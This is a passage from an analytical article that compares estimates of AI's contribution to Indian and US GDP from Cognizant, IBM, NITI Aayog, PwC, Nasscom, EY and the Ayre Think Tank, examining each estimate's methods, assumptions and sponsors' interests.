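| $477 billion to $1 trillion | Extra US GDP per year | Adoption scenarios | 2032 |
| $4.5 trillion | US work that AI could handle | Upper limit | January 2026 |
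| $4.7 trillion | Yearly gains open to the Global 2000 companies | Gap between the best and worst performers | June 2026 |
| $6 trillion | Extra world GDP | Illustration | None |
| $28 billion to $84 billion | Extra Indian GDP per year | Adoption scenarios | None reported |

Cognizant's estimate for US GDP is the most similar to its Indian one. Cognizant announced it in January 2024 with a headline saying that generative AI could "inject $1 trillion" into the US economy over 10 years. The text below the headline makes clear that the $1 trillion is an annual amount, although the headline sounds like it means a ten-year total, or about $100 billion a year.

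Oxford Economics produced the estimate by turning its three adoption scenarios into assumptions about productivity growth and running them through its model of the global economy. Cognizant also reported that about 9% of US workers might lose their jobs and that 1% might struggle to find new ones, so the study at least covered displacement.

In the American scenarios, AI raises productivity by 1.7% to 3.5%, while in the Indian ones it adds 0.7% to 2.1% to GDP. A lower range makes sense for India, where 43% of workers farm.

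The $4.5 trillion counts all the work that AI could do, whether or not anyone uses AI to do it. Cognizant presumably combined its scores of how exposed each American job is to AI with what employers pay for the work. The average score was 39%, which is 30% higher than Cognizant's earlier study had forecast for 2032. Raising the $1 trillion estimate by 30% would give only $1.3 trillion, so most of the increase comes from the broader count rather than from better AI.

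That makes the $4.5 trillion more comparable to India's $830 billion ceiling. The American figure is about 15% of US GDP, and the Indian one is about 21% of India's. India's ceiling should be the smaller share, because India has far more manual workers and Cognizant's own scores are much lower for manual work (12% for construction and 25% for transport) than for legal jobs (63%). India's share is probably larger because Cognizant applied gains reported by employees of large companies to everyone in the country.

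Cognizant calculated the Global 2000 figure by applying the gap between the best and worst performers to every company, which treats them all as if they were among the worst. If companies were spread evenly between the two extremes, the total would be about half as large. One company's extra revenue may also come from another company on the list.

The $6 trillion in the subtitle of Cognizant's report on more than 10,000 workers is 5% of a world GDP of about $120 trillion, and the 5% is an assumption. The same assumption would give India $200 billion a year, more than twice the top of the realistic range. Cognizant's November estimate for India was therefore more cautious than its illustration for the world.

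### The estimates for India

The highest recent estimates come from businesses and government bodies that promote AI. IBM's *AI to Power India's Next Economic Leap* (2026), based on a study with the government's AI programme, IndiaAI, gives a figure of more than $500 billion by 2030. PwC's figure is slightly higher but covers only five sectors, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI May Add More Than $500 Billion to India's Core Sectors*. NITI Aayog worked with the consulting firm McKinsey on an estimate for 2035.

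IndBiz's *AI adoption will add $500 billion to GDP by 2025* (2022), on an Indian government website, covered an older forecast from Nasscom, the association of India's technology companies. The newest estimate is much lower and comes from the Ayre Think Tank, founded by the Antiguan-Canadian philanthropist Calvin Ayre. IANS's *AI could add $79 billion to India's economy in a decade* (2026) reported it on 5 November, two days after The New Indian Express covered Cognizant's study.

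| Sponsor | Published | Amount | Target year | What it measures | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasscom | June 2022 | $450–500 billion | 2025 | Value added to GDP | Potential of AI and data use, 60% of it in four sectors |
| EY | 2025 | 2.6–2.8%, or $104–113 billion on a GDP of $4 trillion | 2030 | Productivity | Analysis of more than 10,000 tasks |
| NITI Aayog and McKinsey | September 2025 | $500–600 billion | 2035 | Yearly GDP above the current path | Model of 850 occupations |
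| PwC | 2025–26 | $550–600 billion | 2035 | "Economic value" in five sectors | PwC's global research |
| IBM and IndiaAI | May 2026 | $543 billion | 2030 | Gap in GDP between limited and extensive use of AI | Executives' expectations |
| Cognizant | November 2026 | $28–84 billion | None reported | Yearly GDP | Employee survey, with assumed adoption and conversion |
| Ayre Think Tank | November 2026 | $79 billion (range $40–119 billion) | After ten years | Yearly GDP | International Monetary Fund (IMF) scenarios |

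### How IBM got to $500 billion

The IBM Institute for Business Value's full report, *From promise to power*, bases its calculation on a survey of 1,500 Indian executives. IBM asked them how much India's GDP would improve by 2030 if companies used AI only for selected purposes, and how much if AI transformed business across the economy. The average answers were 3.02% and 16.91%. Applied to India's 2024 GDP of $3.91 trillion, these percentages come to $118 billion and $661 billion, a difference of $543 billion.

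The estimate of up to $84 billion a year is the extra benefit of using AI extensively instead of modestly, not the benefit of having AI compared with not having it.

The bigger weakness is that executives have no obvious way of knowing what AI will do to the GDP of a country with 600 million workers. In the same survey, 85% of the organisations were still at the pilot stage, so few of these executives had seen what extensive use of AI does even to their own company. One high answer can also distort an average. If nine out of ten executives answered 10% and the tenth answered 80%, the average would be 17%.

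IBM also applied percentages for 2030 to the GDP of 2024. Its "expected GDP by 2030" with extensive AI is $4.571 trillion, which India would pass in 2027 if its economy grew by 5.7% a year. If IBM had applied its percentages to a GDP that had grown at that rate until 2030, the gap between its two scenarios would be about $760 billion. IBM also estimated that 352 million people would need to be AI literate by 2030, by taking the 57% that executives gave for their own workforce and applying it to India's whole labour force, including farmers.

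IBM's two scenarios are fairly close to Cognizant's figures, and the companies differ mainly in which number they put in the headline. IBM estimates $118 billion with limited use of AI, not far above the top of Cognizant's realistic range, and $661 billion with extensive use, somewhat below Cognizant's ceiling.

### What NITI Aayog assumes about displaced workers

NITI Aayog estimated that India's GDP would reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 at its current growth rate of 5.7% a year, and that AI could add $500 billion to $600 billion to that. This would raise growth to about 6.4% or 6.5%. The estimate uses McKinsey's model of 2,100 work activities, which covers robots as well as software, and assumes that industries adopt AI faster than they otherwise would.

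The result depends heavily on what happens to people whose work AI takes over. Suppose AI can do a tenth of the work in a sector with 100 employees. NITI Aayog assumes that the ten people this frees will find other work in the same sector and produce 80% to 100% as much as before. The sector would then produce as much as 108 to 110 people did before.

In Cognizant's terms, NITI Aayog assumes conversion of 80% to 100%. In Cognizant's high scenario, only about 10% of the ceiling remains after both adoption and conversion. This difference alone could explain most of the gap between the two estimates, and NITI Aayog's assumption looks optimistic for a country where most work is informal.

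NITI Aayog treats the $500 billion to $600 billion as only part of AI's contribution. It wants GDP to reach $8.3 trillion in 2035, $1.7 trillion above the current path. Using AI across industries would supply 30–35% of the difference. AI in research and development would supply at least another 20–30%, and innovation in technology services 15–20%. Together these come to between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion a year.

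PwC's estimate is hard to reconcile with NITI Aayog's. NITI Aayog's figure covers 16 sectors, but PwC finds about as much value in agriculture, education, energy, healthcare and manufacturing alone. NITI Aayog puts the gain in manufacturing at $85 billion to $100 billion, so PwC's other four sectors would have to supply at least $450 billion. PwC may be more optimistic, but its "economic value" is probably also broader than GDP.

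### The estimates on one scale

Expressing each amount as a share of GDP reduces the confusion about target years. This table leaves out the PwC and Nasscom figures because it is unclear whether they are yearly additions to GDP.

| Estimate | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Cognizant, realistic scenarios | 0.7–2.1% |
| Ayre Think Tank | 1–3% |
| EY | 2.6–2.8% |
| IBM, limited use | 3.0% |
| Public First | 7% (of gross value added) |
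| NITI Aayog | 7.6–9.1% |
| IBM, extensive use | 16.9% |
| Cognizant, theoretical ceiling | about 21% |

The estimates for limited or gradual adoption are all between about 1% and 3%, so Cognizant's realistic range is low but not an outlier. Higher estimates assume much more adoption, much better use of the time saved, or both.

In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), IMF head Kristalina Georgieva estimates that AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, which would make GDP about 5% higher after ten years. A 5% gain would be worth roughly $205 billion a year to an economy of India's present size, well above Cognizant's realistic range. But India may gain less than the world average. Georgieva puts the share of jobs exposed to AI at about 60% in advanced economies and 40% worldwide, so the average for poorer countries must be below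 40%.

### Cognizant against Ayre

Ayre's $79.1 billion and Cognizant's $84 billion look almost identical, but a reader could easily mistake the "$79 billion in a decade" in the IANS headline for a ten-year total. If it were, AI would add an average of $7.9 billion a year, about a tenth of the $84 billion it adds each year in Cognizant's high scenario once India reaches that level.

The gain would be small even at the end of the decade. If it totalled $79.1 billion and grew by the same amount each year, it would rise from $1.4 billion in the first year to $14.4 billion in the tenth.

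This reading is wrong, though. In the text of the article, IANS says that AI could raise India's GDP by $79.1 billion "after ten years". Other coverage of the same study is clearer. RNA News' *Rwanda to gain US$237 million GDP boost if it capitalises on AI* (2026) explains that the researchers applied IMF scenarios to each country's economy to estimate how much higher the level of its GDP would be after ten years. EconoTimes' *Ayre Index Estimates US$360 Billion Gap in Modeled Economic Gains* (2026) also describes the results as increases in the level of economies.

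In the tenth year, India would produce $79.1 billion more than it would have without AI. Ayre's moderate estimate is thus 6% below the top of Cognizant's range, and the two ranges mostly overlap. If the gain grew by the same amount each year, the ten-year total would be about $435 billion.

Ayre's three figures for India, $39.6 billion, $79.1 billion and $118.7 billion, are almost exactly 1%, 2% and 3% of $3.96 trillion. This suggests the researchers applied round percentages to roughly today's GDP. With NITI Aayog's GDP projection for 2035, the moderate figure would be $132 billion.

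The agreement between the two estimates only mildly supports either one. Cognizant started from employees' answers and Ayre from the IMF's work, so neither seems to have copied the other. But Cognizant could have reached almost any figure below its ceiling by choosing different values for adoption and conversion, and Ayre's range is wide. EconoTimes notes that Ayre calls the total for the less prepared countries "illustrative" on the report page.

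### Nasscom's forecast for 2025

In June 2022, Nasscom estimated that AI and better use of data could add $450 billion to $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025, so its forecast can now be tested. It expected 60% of this, or $270 billion to $300 billion, to come from four sectors: consumer goods and retail, banking and insurance, energy and industry, and healthcare.

India's GDP was about $3.2 trillion in 2021 and is now around $4 trillion. If Nasscom meant that AI would raise yearly GDP by $450 billion to $500 billion by 2025, AI would have to account for more than half of the growth in between. That is very hard to believe when only 15% of the Indian enterprises surveyed for EY's 2025 report had generative AI in everyday operation, and 91% of the executives in Cognizant's study still saw no effect on revenue in 2026.

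Nasscom may have meant a total over four years. In that case, if the gain grew evenly, AI would have added $180 billion to $200 billion in 2025, or about 5% of GDP. This is less extreme but still more than twice the top of Cognizant's range, which is for a later and much better generation of AI.

The investment figures also make the forecast look doubtful. IndBiz reported that Indian AI investment would reach $881 million in 2023, growing by 30.8% a year. At that rate, investment from 2022 to 2025 would total about $4.2 billion. A gain of $450 billion would be more than 100 times that amount. Companies also spend money on staff and data that they may not record as AI investment, but that spending would have to be very large to make such a return plausible. IndBiz also wrongly describes the $881 million as 2.5% of a worldwide total of $340 billion, when it is about 0.26%.

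None of this disproves the forecast. Nasscom counted all kinds of AI, including older systems that detect fraud or predict demand, which may have helped companies without anyone noticing. GDP statistics don't list AI's contribution separately, so a GDP of $4 trillion is compatible with AI having added a lot or nothing. To check the figure, a researcher would need to know what Nasscom thought GDP would be in 2025 without AI, compare that with actual GDP, and estimate how much of any difference was due to AI rather than exports, the weather or government spending.

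Estimates for individual industries would be easier to check. If Nasscom had predicted how much AI would cut the cost of processing a loan, for example, researchers could have compared banks that adopted AI early with similar banks that waited. NITI Aayog has made its estimate somewhat easier to check by publishing its growth path without the extra AI adoption and separate figures for finance and manufacturing. Cognizant's estimate would be harder to check than Nasscom's unless Cognizant also publishes a target year.

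### The sponsors and the use of such estimates

Nearly every sponsor benefits if people believe AI is worth a lot to India. Nasscom represents companies that sell technology. EY, PwC and McKinsey advise clients on using it. IBM sells cloud computing and AI, and its study recommends that India build a "sovereign hybrid" cloud, which combines local control of data with outside services. IndiaAI runs the government programme that such a study helps justify.

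NITI Aayog doesn't sell anything, but McKinsey supplied the model for its estimate and two McKinsey partners sat on its expert council. The Ayre Think Tank has no obvious product to promote, but it launched its index at a Commonwealth summit, where a large number for each country was likely to attract attention.

A sponsor's commercial interest doesn't reliably predict the size of its estimate. Cognizant sells AI services too, and its realistic range is the lowest in the table. Commercial interest may have more influence on which number a sponsor publicises and what it recommends. IBM, for example, could have led with the $118 billion that its executives expected from limited use of AI.

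The World Bank (2026) used illustrative scenarios to study whether AI could reverse the slowdown in global growth and what would determine which countries benefit. Global productivity growth has fallen from about 1.4% a year in the 2000s to an expected 0.8% this decade, so even a modest boost would matter. Estimates of AI's effect on whole economies vary widely, according to the World Bank's *Global Monthly July 2026* (2026). Even a rough scenario can still help governments plan by showing which assumptions matter most. In NITI Aayog's case, the obvious one is whether displaced workers find equally productive jobs, which the government can influence.

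Some decisions also don't need a precise figure. The India AI Mission has a budget of over 10,000 crore rupees for five years, or about $230 million a year. If AI could add even $28 billion a year to GDP, the mission would need to cause only 1% of that gain to add more to GDP than it costs. The case for the spending would be much the same if the potential gain were $84 billion or $500 billion. It depends more on whether the mission causes any of the gain, which none of these estimates measures.

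If India's governments collected 18% of any extra GDP in tax, an $84 billion increase in GDP would bring in about $15 billion a year and a $500 billion increase would bring in $90 billion. A finance ministry that borrowed against the larger revenue and got the smaller one would be short by $75 billion a year.
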